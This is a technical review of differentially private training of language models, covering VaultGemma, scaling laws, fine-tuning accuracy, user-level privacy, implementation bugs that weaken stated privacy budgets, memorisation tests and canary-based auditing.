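VaultGemma does best where common patterns in language are enough and loses most on hard questions and specific facts. Google describes its quality as about that of non-private models from five years earlier. Google's example is GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which scores 47.9% on HellaSwag, higher than VaultGemma, and 6.0% on TriviaQA, lower than VaultGemma.

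The gap probably comes from a difference in training recipes as well as from noise. VaultGemma follows the recipe of Gemma 2, and Gemma 3 is a newer generation with a better one.

The guarantee also covers less than "ε = 2" might suggest, because it applies to individual sequences. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can learn one that occurs in many. A long document fills several sequences, and a single document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. Under the simple rule for groups, which multiplies ε by the number of copies, a short document with seven copies has an ε of 14. Google suggests user-level protection where it is clear which data belongs to whom, but this is rarely clear for text from the web.

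No larger open model trained privately from the start seems to have followed VaultGemma. Sinha (2026), one of VaultGemma's developers, still used it as the example of differential privacy at production scale in a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

### Trading compute, data and privacy

Google chose VaultGemma's settings with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues developed the first version in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, and fitted the loss as a function of the number of parameters, the number of steps, and the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient, which is σC/B, as in any DP-SGD step.

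A separate calculation, privacy accounting, gives the smallest σ allowed for a given ε, δ, dataset size, batch size and number of steps, and therefore the noise in the average. The fitted function then predicts the loss from that noise, so McKenna and colleagues could estimate results for batch sizes they never ran. The method assumes that the privacy noise far outweighs the randomness of which examples land in a batch, and they note that the method may understate the benefit of large batches.

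McKenna and colleagues' main finding is that private training calls for a much smaller model. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The operations saved go into larger batches and more steps. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10 they find that 1,000 to 100,000 is typically a good ratio. VaultGemma's training run used about 53,000.

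Computing power, data and ε can partly replace one another, but increasing only one soon stops helping. With larger batches, for example, each record is used more often, which requires a larger σ unless the operator also has more records. With 100 million people contributing one sequence each, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the predicted loss stops improving at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Extra chips beyond that point would be wasted unless the operator also found more people or accepted a larger ε. Without differential privacy, adding computing power keeps helping.

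McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations to train a one-billion-parameter model well. VaultGemma reached ε = 2 partly because its privacy unit was a sequence, and it had more than 12 billion sequences. A federation that wants to protect people has to use a person as the unit, so its dataset size is the number of people who contribute data.

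The laws come from pretraining on fixed-length sequences, and McKenna and colleagues leave open whether they also hold for fine-tuning. The laws seem reliable for pretraining. The VaultGemma team refined the method, mainly by estimating the best learning rate for each setting, and their model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a task and needs far less data. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reported small losses. RoBERTa-Large reached 87.8% accuracy at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy, on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-2 models were fine-tuned at ε = 6.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ to write sentences from structured data. The smallest scored 38.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, and the largest scored 43.8,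 compared with 48.1 for the non-private baseline.

Newer results are less favourable. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. They trained at a single site, with one training example as the privacy unit. The table shows accuracy on MNLI (33% by chance) and on sorting news into four topics (25% by chance).

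| Model | Task | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | News | 92.6% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| | MNLI | 87.2% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | News | 91.6% | 86.2% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| | MNLI | 80.6% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | News | 90.1% | 77.1% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| | MNLI | 79.5% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| VaultGemma-1B | News | 90.7% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
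| | MNLI | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.7% | 36.3% |

Going from no privacy to ε = 8 lowers accuracy by between 5 and 31 points. Tightening the budget to ε = 3 lowers it by at most another 2.1 points, but limits the increase in an attacker's odds to a factor of about 20, instead of about 3,000. An operator who has already accepted the noise should therefore usually choose the stricter budget.

The likely reason is that ε falls quickly as σ grows. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) doubled σ from 0.5 to 1.0 in an experiment with a small model, and ε fell from 30 to 6. Lowering ε from 8 to 3 therefore takes only a moderate increase in noise.

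Noor and colleagues also ran a matched comparison at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with the same learning rate and a batch size of 64 for all runs. Clipping without noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on either task, and it raised VaultGemma's MNLI accuracy from 54.1% to 63.9%. Adding noise then lowered Llama's MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 47.4%. VaultGemma reached only 47.8% on the news task, compared with 83.3% in the table, where ε was the same but Noor and colleagues had chosen settings for each model. Training settings therefore made a difference of more than 35 points, far more than the choice between ε = 3 and ε = 8. A batch of 64 is very small for private training, so some of the accuracy loss in these experiments is probably avoidable.

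*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) finds that the accuracy loss also varies widely between fine-tuning methods. In its tests, training all the parameters gave the best overall balance of privacy and accuracy, and LoRA was a reasonable choice when computing power was limited.

Direct evidence on distributed fine-tuning is thin. In *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) simulated five organisations that tuned a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, each adding its own noise. At every ε from 0.5 to 5, the models picked the preferred answer less often than a model trained on pooled data, which did so 67% of the time. But the results varied irregularly with ε, and with a 16-million-parameter model and 120 pairs of answers, chance could explain much of that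 variation. Their formula sets ε for a single release, so if each organisation released one update in each of the 50 rounds, an ε of 5 per release would give a total ε of about 62.

### Errors of fact

Accuracy on a classification task is weak evidence that a model's statements are true. Ramesh and colleagues tested truthfulness by fine-tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. They then had the model write articles from titles alone and used another language model to check each claim against the original. All the test articles were newer than GPT-J's pretraining data, which ends in 2020.

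| Share of claims that were correct | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The 6.1-point drop from 37.7% to 31.6% is larger than the 4.8 points that ordinary fine-tuning had gained. At ε = 8, private fine-tuning taught the model nothing measurable about AI systems that appeared after 2020. On science, where the older pretraining data already covered many of the concepts, it kept about a third of the gain.

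Human annotators saw the same trend at ε = 16. In the better articles, they found that the source supported 32% of the private model's claims and 54% of the ordinary model's.

Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, is roughly the number of next tokens over which the model spreads its prediction, so lower is better. On many of the science topics, the private model had a lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false claims, so comparing perplexities would not have revealed the problem. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more tokens, and they suggest that some of that probability goes to wrong answers.

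In a smaller experiment, they taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it did not learn even facts that appeared that often. These thresholds won't apply to other datasets, since VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2 from a far larger one. But the problem is general, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish useful rare facts from private ones.

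### Protecting a person instead of a text

Most fine-tuning results are for privacy guarantees that cover a single example. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead protected everything a person had written. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model at a single site on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written 2 of the emails, and the most prolific had written 5,049.

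They compared two methods. One keeps at most a fixed number of emails per sender and adds enough noise to hide that many at once. The other picks senders at random, averages the gradients from up to ten pieces of each sender's text, and clips that average. The second did slightly better. Its perplexity rose from 28.3 at ε = 8 to 33.4 at ε = 1, compared with 18.6 without privacy.

These figures combine the accuracy lost by adding any noise with the further accuracy lost by protecting whole senders. The theoretical floor for convex problems, which is proportional to 1/(nε) for n protected units, gives a rough idea of the second loss. The 240,173 emails came from about 18,000 senders, so protecting senders instead of emails raises the floor about 13-fold at the same ε. A federation of phones can make up for this by recruiting more phones, but a group of hospitals cannot easily find more patients.

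With very few units, a model may learn almost nothing from private training. Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned on book summaries, treating each book as one unit, which gave them fewer than 200 units. Perplexity was 24.1 without privacy, 27.4 at ε = 0.5 and 27.0 at ε = 8, so a budget sixteen times larger removed about an eighth of the increase in perplexity.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* reports that picking users at random works significantly better than picking examples at random when the privacy guarantee must be strong or computing power is plentiful.

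### Medical images and very large budgets

Private training is harder on images and medical records because the datasets are smaller. In Capano and colleagues' simulated federation, central noise at ε = 1 lowered accuracy by about 5 points, but the task was recognizing handwritten digits, which is easy. In the earlier work on heart recordings, noise on activations lowered accuracy by about 9 points at ε = 10. A hospital might have 10,000 scans, about a millionth of the number of sequences used to train VaultGemma. By the 1/(nε) rule, a model of the same size would need an ε a million times larger for the same floor.

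Ziller and colleagues argued in 2024 that medical researchers should consider budgets of that kind. They think a very large ε still stops realistic reconstruction attacks and reduces accuracy only slightly, so training without any noise is hard to justify. McKenna and colleagues cite this work when they note that an ε above 1,000 can be effective against reconstruction, although an ε of 1,000 already gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference.

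Both statements can be true because the two attacks need different amounts of information. Suppose a record contains a secret that could equally well be any of M values. An attacker who never sees a model trained on it guesses right with probability 1/M. Under the definition of differential privacy, the model can raise this to at most

e^ε / M + δ

For a random ten-digit number, M is 10 billion. The first term is about 0.00003% at ε = 8 and only 5% at ε = 20, although an ε of 20 permits near-certain membership inference. At ε = 1,000, there is no limit on recovering any secret with fewer than about 1,440 random bits. A scan contains hundreds of thousands of bits, so there could in principle still be a limit on recovering it exactly.

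But much of a scan is predictable from other scans, and an attacker may need only a small part of the rest. Whether a patient has a tumour is a single bit, and so is whether an image the attacker already has was in a cancer dataset. At ε = 1,000, the definition of differential privacy doesn't rule out an attacker learning either one. For these questions, the case for very large budgets rests on the poor performance of known attacks, which is the kind of evidence differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary.

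Noor and colleagues found some support for Ziller's side in language models. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, some of them 50 times. For a value planted 50 times, the simple rule for groups turns an ε of 8 per example into 400 and raises δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. Their attack gave the model the text that came before each value. It recovered 94–98% of the values planted 50 times when the model was trained without differential privacy, and none at ε = 8. However, the attacker could only query the model, and a stronger one might do better.

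Differential privacy can constrain training even at very large budgets. McKenna and colleagues found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters in pretraining at ε = 1,000 was closer to the ratio at ε = 1 than to the ratio without privacy. An operator pretraining a language model at such a budget would still have to accept a much smaller model, while getting almost no formal protection.

### Whether public data is public

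Most of the good results above start from a model trained on web text without differential privacy. Tramèr and colleagues objected in 2024 that such text should not be treated as public, because people may have posted it for a particular audience, or others may have posted it about them, and few of them agreed to its use in training. The VaultGemma team raises the same concern and warns that calling a fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security.

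The objection doesn't affect the guarantee itself, which protects a hospital's records whatever the starting model has memorised. But it doesn't cover what the same patients wrote on a web forum.

A related objection is that if the pretraining data contained the benchmark task, or very similar text, private fine-tuning has little left to learn and so appears to lose little accuracy. The results of Ramesh and colleagues fit this, since private fine-tuning preserved the least performance where the material was newest. VaultGemma's row in the fine-tuning table also fits. At ε = 8 it scores 37.7% on MNLI, not far above guessing, while Gemma-3-1B scores 72.9%. Part of that gap exists without private fine-tuning, but a developer who requires privacy in both pretraining and fine-tuning currently gets a model that can barely do this task.

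Attacks may also work better when the fine-tuning data resembles the pretraining data. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model at ε = 8 on data similar to its pretraining data and on dissimilar data. They scored membership attacks from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). With prefix tuning, which trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, the strongest attack scored 0.90 on similar data and 0.63 on dissimilar data. With LoRA, the scores were 0.71 and 0.64. When they trained only the last layer, the strongest attack scored higher on dissimilar data.

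These scores may be unreliable, because some of the attacks reached 0.80 at ε = 0.1, where a valid guarantee allows at most about 0.55. Either the guarantee did not hold in those runs, or the attack detected some difference between the groups of texts other than membership. Either problem could also affect the scores at ε = 8.

### The measurements side by side

The table gives δ where the source states it alongside the result. In every row but the last, one operator held all the data and added the noise itself.

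| Task and model | ε | δ | Privacy unit | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, VaultGemma 1B (HellaSwag) | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Sequence of 1,024 tokens | 39.1% | 61.0% (Gemma 3 1B) |
| Sentence inference (MNLI), Gemma-2-2B, matched settings | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | Training example | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Sentences from structured data, largest GPT-2 | 6.8 | 10⁻⁵ | Training example | BLEU 43.8 | BLEU 48.1 |
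| Correct claims about recent AI, GPT-J 6B | 8 | | Sequence of 512 tokens | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| Enron emails, GPT-2 small | 8 | | All emails from one sender | Perplexity 28.3 | Perplexity 18.6 |
| Typing in English, Gboard (phones upload encrypted data; a program in attested hardware adds the noise) | 4.7 | 10⁻¹⁰ | All data on one device | About the same as an earlier private model | No comparison |

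## How the delivered budget departs from the stated one

The values of ε in the comparison above are stated budgets. Each comes from a proof about an idealised algorithm, and a real program can depart from that algorithm at any stage. In distributed training, each hospital or phone may run its own copy of the program, which the other parties usually can't inspect.

### Shuffled batches

The proof for DP-SGD assumes independent sampling, but most programs use shuffled batches because hardware works best with fixed batch sizes and fetching random records from a large dataset is slow. Many operators still report the ε for independent sampling.

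Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much ε can be understated when training shuffles the data but the privacy analysis assumes independent sampling. For one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling but above 10.994 with shuffling. Leaving δ aside, an attacker's odds that a given record was in the training data can then rise by a factor of almost 60,000 instead of 7.

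If the program used the records in a fixed, known order, ε would be about 10.997, so shuffling provides almost no protection here. To see why, suppose every other record has a gradient of length C pointing left, while the target's gradient points right. If the target is missing, a blank record with a gradient of zero replaces it to keep the batches the same size. Apart from the noise, all the batches have the same sum except the one with the target or the blank. That sum differs from the others by 2C if the target is present and by C if it is not. An attacker can look for the batch that differs and estimate by how much, almost as if the order had been known. With independent sampling, the batches vary in size and the target may be in none of them, so the other records don't reveal its position.

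*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap by attacking shuffled training. The table combines its lower bounds, at δ = 10⁻⁵, with the calculated results.

| Setting | ε stated for independent sampling | ε with shuffling, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, σ = 0.5 | 1.96 | 10.994 |
| Calculated, σ = 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.26 |
| Clothing images, batches of 100 | 1.0 | 3.46 |
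| Clothing images, batches of 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Published settings for a model of scene photographs | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Published settings for a CIFAR-10 model | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The gap tends to be largest with small batches and little noise. In the last two rows, the attacker controlled every gradient, which no real attacker is likely to do, but the definition of differential privacy has to hold even then. Some programs also cut the data into batches first and shuffle only the order of the batches. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 1.00 for that shortcut when the stated ε was 0.1.

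Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the gap remains over several passes, and gave a practical way to sample independently from very large datasets. The *VaultGemma* team adapted this method to draw a random batch, then pad it with blanks or cut it to a fixed size. The padding made up less than 2% of the batch. Gboard's DP-FTRL avoids the problem because its privacy proof doesn't rely on sampling.

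### Records that count for more than the proof allows

The noise has to be scaled to the sensitivity, which is the largest change that one record can make to the sum. If a program gets the sensitivity wrong, it adds the wrong amount of noise.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found an error in the published code for backpropagation clipping. The code trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 98.9% accuracy with a stated ε of 0.21. The team trained 100,000 models on the standard digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. Their attack detected the extra image in 4.9% of the models trained on it and falsely reported it in 0.17% of the others. These rates imply that the actual ε was almost certainly above 2.79.

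The code divided by the batch size twice. It computed the error as an average over 4,096 examples, which shrank each example's gradient by a factor of 4,096 before clipping. One example could still contribute the full clipping norm to the average. The code also divided the sensitivity by 4,096, which would have been correct only if clipping came before averaging, so it added noise that was 4,096 times too small. Since ρ grows with the inverse square of the noise, the provable ρ was about 17 million times the stated one. The measured 2.79 is probably far below the true worst case. Adding the right amount of noise made the model much less accurate.

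Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest checking that the gradient for a batch is never longer than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity, a simple test that the faulty code failed.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes a more general test. It runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record and forces every noisy step in the second run to return the same output as in the first. If the program is correct, only the inputs to the noisy steps can differ, and by no more than the declared sensitivity. Any other difference means private data has leaked into a part of the program that adds no noise.

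Tests of 12 open-source libraries found 13 violations. One program removed extreme values from the data but then computed its result from the original data, so a single outlier could change the result without limit. Another declared a sensitivity of 2 instead of the correct 4, which the original research code had used. The error seems to date from the code's move to a new package. The tests found nothing wrong with JAX Privacy, the library that VaultGemma used for clipping and noise, but they could have missed problems on datasets or code paths that the testers didn't try.

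### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the gradients, then divides by the batch size. If the operator fixes the batch size in advance, the division is post-processing and reveals nothing more. Many programs instead calculate it from the number of records in the dataset. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual analysis is wrong for these programs because it covers the noisy sum but not the division. With one more record, the program divides by a slightly larger number, so all the noise becomes slightly smaller. Someone who knows the other records can detect this, because every parameter of the model provides another sample of the noise.

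For a model with d parameters trained on N records for T steps, adding one record shifts the attacker's estimate of the noise level by roughly √(2dT)/N standard errors, regardless of σ. For a hospital with 1,000 records and a model with a million parameters, the shift is 1.4 standard errors after a single step, which alone corresponds to an ε of about 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a run of VaultGemma's size, the shift would be about 0.001 standard errors after all 100,000 steps.

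Wang and colleagues prove that the stated guarantee fails when every record takes part in every step. With random sampling, they prove only a weaker guarantee, which doesn't establish that more information leaks than stated. Their attacks on four published programs all showed more leakage than the stated guarantee allows, but each attack covered one step on datasets of four and five records. They also cite an earlier audit of Opacus, Meta's library for private training. For a small dataset, Opacus gave an ε of about 1.2, but the audited value was about 2.5. On large datasets, the two values agreed.

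The leak matters only if the dataset size, N, is secret. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* recommends that users enter N themselves or release it with noise. A group of hospitals could also agree on a fixed divisor before training.

### Random numbers and rounding

A computer normally calculates random noise from a short starting value, the seed, so anyone who learns the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it. Most differential privacy libraries use standard generators whose state a program can save and restore, which helps developers repeat an experiment. An operator who publishes the seed so that others can reproduce a training run also reveals the noise. Keeping a 32-bit seed secret gives little protection, since an attacker can try all 4.3 billion possibilities. Generators designed for cryptography avoid this weakness.

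Rounding causes a subtler leak. For example, a computer that stores three significant digits might add noise to a true value that is either 0 or 1. If the value is 0 and the noise is 0.0123, the output is 0.0123. If the value is 1, the noise would have to be −0.9877 to give the same output, but the nearest numbers the computer can store are −0.988 and −0.987. Anyone who sees 0.0123 therefore knows that the value was 0. A mechanism that can produce such outputs doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, unless their total probability is at most δ.

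Real computers store more digits but have the same gaps. In 2012, Mironov showed that this kind of attack worked against all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then publicly available. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues extended it in 2022 to Gaussian noise, including the noise in DP-SGD. Whole-number noise, which secure aggregation already requires, has no such gaps. However, Jin and colleagues found that the time a program takes to draw this noise can reveal how large it is.

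Damaged data can also get past clipping. Computers represent undefined results as NaN ("not a number"), and a test of whether NaN is greater than the clipping norm is always false. The program may then leave the record unclipped and pass NaN on to the final output, which reveals that the record was in the dataset. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* found poor handling of such values in most of the libraries it tested for this.

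### Steps that nobody counted

Suppose an operator trains 20 models with different learning rates, each with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and publishes the most accurate. The choice depends on all 20 runs, so stating ε = 1 is wrong. If each run leaks about as much as a single release with Gaussian noise, their combined ε is about 5.4. The operator can lower the total by drawing the number of runs at random and publishing only the winner. Liu and Talwar proved in 2018 that, with δ = 0 and a suitable distribution, the total is at most three times the ε of one run.

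Tuning on the private data without noise is worse, because one unusual record could then determine which setting is chosen, and no ε limits what that choice reveals. Noor and colleagues compared several configurations before the private fine-tuning described earlier, and their ε covers only a final run. This is harmless with public data, but a hospital that did the same with patient records would understate its privacy budget.

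Programs also use private data while preparing for training. One popular library builds its list of possible labels from the records, so if only one patient has a certain diagnosis, the list reveals that the patient is in the data. A program for generating synthetic data ran two noisy steps on the same column but counted only one toward the privacy budget, so the true total was 2ε. Even VaultGemma uses a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, that Google built without differential privacy, so the guarantee for the training run doesn't cover the text used to build the tokenizer.

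### Wrong settings and undisclosed ones

A correct program still gives the wrong guarantee if someone enters the wrong numbers. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated three such errors in a run with a stated ε of 8.

| Error | True ε |
|---|---|
| The noise matches a clipping norm of C/2, but the program clips at C | 21.98 |
| The program samples records at twice the rate used in the calculation | 18.88 |
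| Training runs for twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 |

Sometimes the operator publishes no budget to compare with. Apple announced in 2016 that it would collect some usage data with differential privacy, adding the noise on each user's device, but didn't disclose ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out in 2017 from experiments and the code of macOS 10.12. Each report had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system's limits allowed a total of 16 per day across its four original uses, which included emoji and new words. Adding the epsilons gives a limit of 480 over a 30-day month. A device that sent fewer reports would have lost less privacy, but users could learn very little about their total exposure from the figure for a single report.

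### Text that appears many times

A correct guarantee can also cover less than readers suppose. Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation on about a million samples spread evenly across the sources of the model's training text. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether the model produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its training text.

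In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test with 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained similarly but without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. The noise may not explain the whole difference, because Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large and larger models generally memorise more.

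Neither result contradicts VaultGemma's guarantee, which counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit. Under the simple rule for groups, a passage in five sequences has an ε of 10, so the odds can rise by a factor of about 22,000. If each of the five source documents also appeared seven times in the training mixture, ε would be 70 and the rule would guarantee nothing.

Google's test was also likely to miss memorised text if the model had memorised only a small share of the data. Finding none in a million random samples is consistent with a memorisation rate of up to about three in a million. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens contain about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so the model could have memorised several hundred thousand of them without such a test detecting any.

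Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check whether or how often it contained the passages they tested. A good language model can complete some predictable text that it has never seen, but this can't explain every case. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, which looks random, the model produced the correct second half. When they asked it for the contact details of people with common names, 2 of 200 answers contained details of real people, but they don't treat those two answers as evidence of memorisation.

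In the matched runs of their November 2026 audit, Noor and colleagues planted each email address or phone number between 1 and 50 times. Without differential privacy, Gemma-2-2B revealed 47% of the values that appeared 5 times and 88% of those that appeared 10 times. VaultGemma took more copies to reveal values, but it still revealed 46% of those that appeared 50 times, because the guarantee from its pretraining doesn't cover data added later. Clipping without noise barely changed that figure.

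With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the attack recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts across four models. As at ε = 8, the guarantee is too weak to explain this result for values with 50 copies in the training data, so the noise evidently gave more protection than the proof guarantees, at least against this attack. VaultGemma's completions of Pile passages may be a different case, because some of those passages could have appeared far more than 50 times in its training data.

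A device-level guarantee in a federation covers all of one phone's training data, so it doesn't matter how many times an address appears on that phone. But if fifty people have typed the same person's address on their own phones, the guarantee for one device doesn't cover it.

### Budgets that are too pessimistic

A stated budget can also overstate the privacy loss. In the 10,000-step example with independent sampling, Chua and colleagues got the limit of 1.96 from an accountant that tracks the whole distribution of the loss. Rényi accounting, an older method, gives 3.43 for the same run. An operator required to stay within 2 who used Rényi accounting would add more noise and lose accuracy, although the original run already met the requirement.

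Bugs can also make a program report more privacy loss than occurred. SmartNoise SQL, a tool for private database queries, used 1/δ instead of the logarithm of 1/δ in its formula for adding up the loss from many queries. At δ = 10⁻⁶, that is a million rather than about 14. The result was so large that the program always used a cruder rule, which overstated the loss.

Better accounting can't remove all the slack in the stated budget. Proofs for DP-SGD generally assume that the attacker sees every noisy update, and nobody has a tight general proof for an attacker who sees only the final model. The delivered budget against that attacker may be much lower than the stated one. In federated learning, however, clients receive a new model in every round they join, so an attacker among them can see many intermediate models.

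## Testing a budget by repeated attack, and what such tests cannot show

Someone who doubts a stated budget can audit it without reading the program by playing the guessing game many times and counting the wins. Tramèr and colleagues did this with the faulty code for backpropagation clipping. Such an audit can show that a budget is false, but showing that one is true is much harder, and for some guarantees it is impossible.

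### A classic audit, step by step

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set out a procedure for DP-SGD that later audits build on. It uses a canary, an artificial example that the auditor inserts into the training data to see whether an attack can detect it. In federated learning, the canary can also be an artificial update. The audit goes like this:

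1. Choose a dataset D, and make a second dataset D′ by adding the canary.
2. Train many models on D and equally many on D′, with fresh noise each time.
3. Measure each model's error on the canary. The error is usually lower if the model was trained on it.
4. Guess "canary present" for every model whose error is below some cut-off.
5. Count the detections among the models trained on D′ and the false alarms among the others.
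6. Replace the two observed rates with cautious ones: the lowest detection rate and the highest false alarm rate that the counts reasonably allow.
7. Solve for ε.

The last step is the calculation from the guessing game, now with δ included. Differential privacy requires that

detection rate ≤ e^ε · false alarm rate + δ

so the delivered ε must be at least

ln((detection rate − δ) / false alarm rate)

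The cautious rates usually come from Clopper–Pearson intervals, an exact method for estimating a proportion from a count. Using these rates can change the result a lot. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) attacked an image classifier with a stated ε of 4, using 1,000 models trained with the extra example and 1,000 trained without it. They detected the example in 1.7% of the first group and raised a false alarm for 0.2% of the second. If these were the true rates, ε would be at least 2.1. But there were only two false alarms, and a true false alarm rate of 0.7% could produce so few by chance. The true detection rate could also be as low as 1.0%. With these cautious rates, the audit showed only that ε was at least 0.31.

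The auditor also has to choose the cut-off without looking at the models used to measure the attack's error rates. Otherwise, the cut-off may fit random variation in those models and make the attack look better than it is. Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models on each dataset to choose the cut-off, then another 500 on each to measure the error rates.

The choice of canary matters even more. A common way to plant a detectable trace in an image classifier is to add a white square to the corner of some images and give them a wrong label. These images produce long gradients, but clipping shortens them. With this canary, the largest ε Jagielski and colleagues could show was 0.11, even for training without any noise. They then designed a canary that points in the direction where the ordinary data varies least, so its gradient stands out even after clipping. An auditor can also insert k copies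 of a canary, but must then divide the resulting ε by k, because the guarantee for k copies is weaker.

### How many runs a result needs

If an attack raises no false alarms in n runs, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.7/n, at the 95% confidence level that most audits use. The detection rate is equally uncertain. So even a perfect attack can't establish an ε above about ln(n/3.7). The table ignores δ.

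| Highest ε that a perfect attack can show | Training runs with the canary, and again without it |
|---|---|
| 3.3 | 100 |
| 5.6 | 1,000 |
| 8 | about 11,000 |
| 10 | about 81,000 |
| 20 | about 1.8 billion |

An auditor who makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs of each kind can rule out an ε of 5 but not an ε of 6, even if the program adds no noise at all.

Training a small model 1,000 times is feasible. Nasr and colleagues' simplest experiments in 2021 took 3,000 hours of GPU time. Repeating the training of a federated model that often is not feasible. Google's Spanish keyboard model trained for six days, so 1,000 runs with a canary and 1,000 without one would take 33 years. Each repetition on real users' data would also further reduce their privacy. The audits described here used public or random data instead, so they tested a program and its settings rather than a specific deployment.

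Confirming the ε of a correct program is even harder, because the program's noise prevents a perfect attack. With Gaussian noise, the attacks that come closest to the true ε almost never raise a false alarm, so the auditor has to wait for very rare events. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) needed 100 million observations before the formula above came close to the true ε.

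### What the auditor sees and controls

The proof for DP-SGD holds even against an attacker who sees every noisy update and can insert any gradient. An auditor may have much less power. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues tested attackers with six levels of access.

| The auditor sees | The auditor controls | Who might have this power |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model's answers | Nothing; one ordinary example is present or absent | Any user of the model |
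| The finished model | One specially designed example | Someone who contributes a record |
| Every intermediate model | One specially designed example | A client that plants a record in its own data |
| Every intermediate model | A new designed example at each step | A client that keeps changing its data |
| Every intermediate model | One gradient at each step | A client that changes its software |
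| Every intermediate model | One gradient at each step, and all the other data | Practically nobody |

Attackers with more power generally got higher results. On a dataset of shopping records, with a stated ε of 2, the attack showed an ε of 0.25 when the attacker had one designed example and access to every intermediate model, and 0.37 when the example could change at each step. With full control of the data, the attack showed an ε of 3.6 for a stated ε of 4. In that last test, the auditor trained in a way no real operator would, choosing data that the starting model already labelled perfectly and setting the learning rate to zero, so that almost nothing except the noise could hide the canary.

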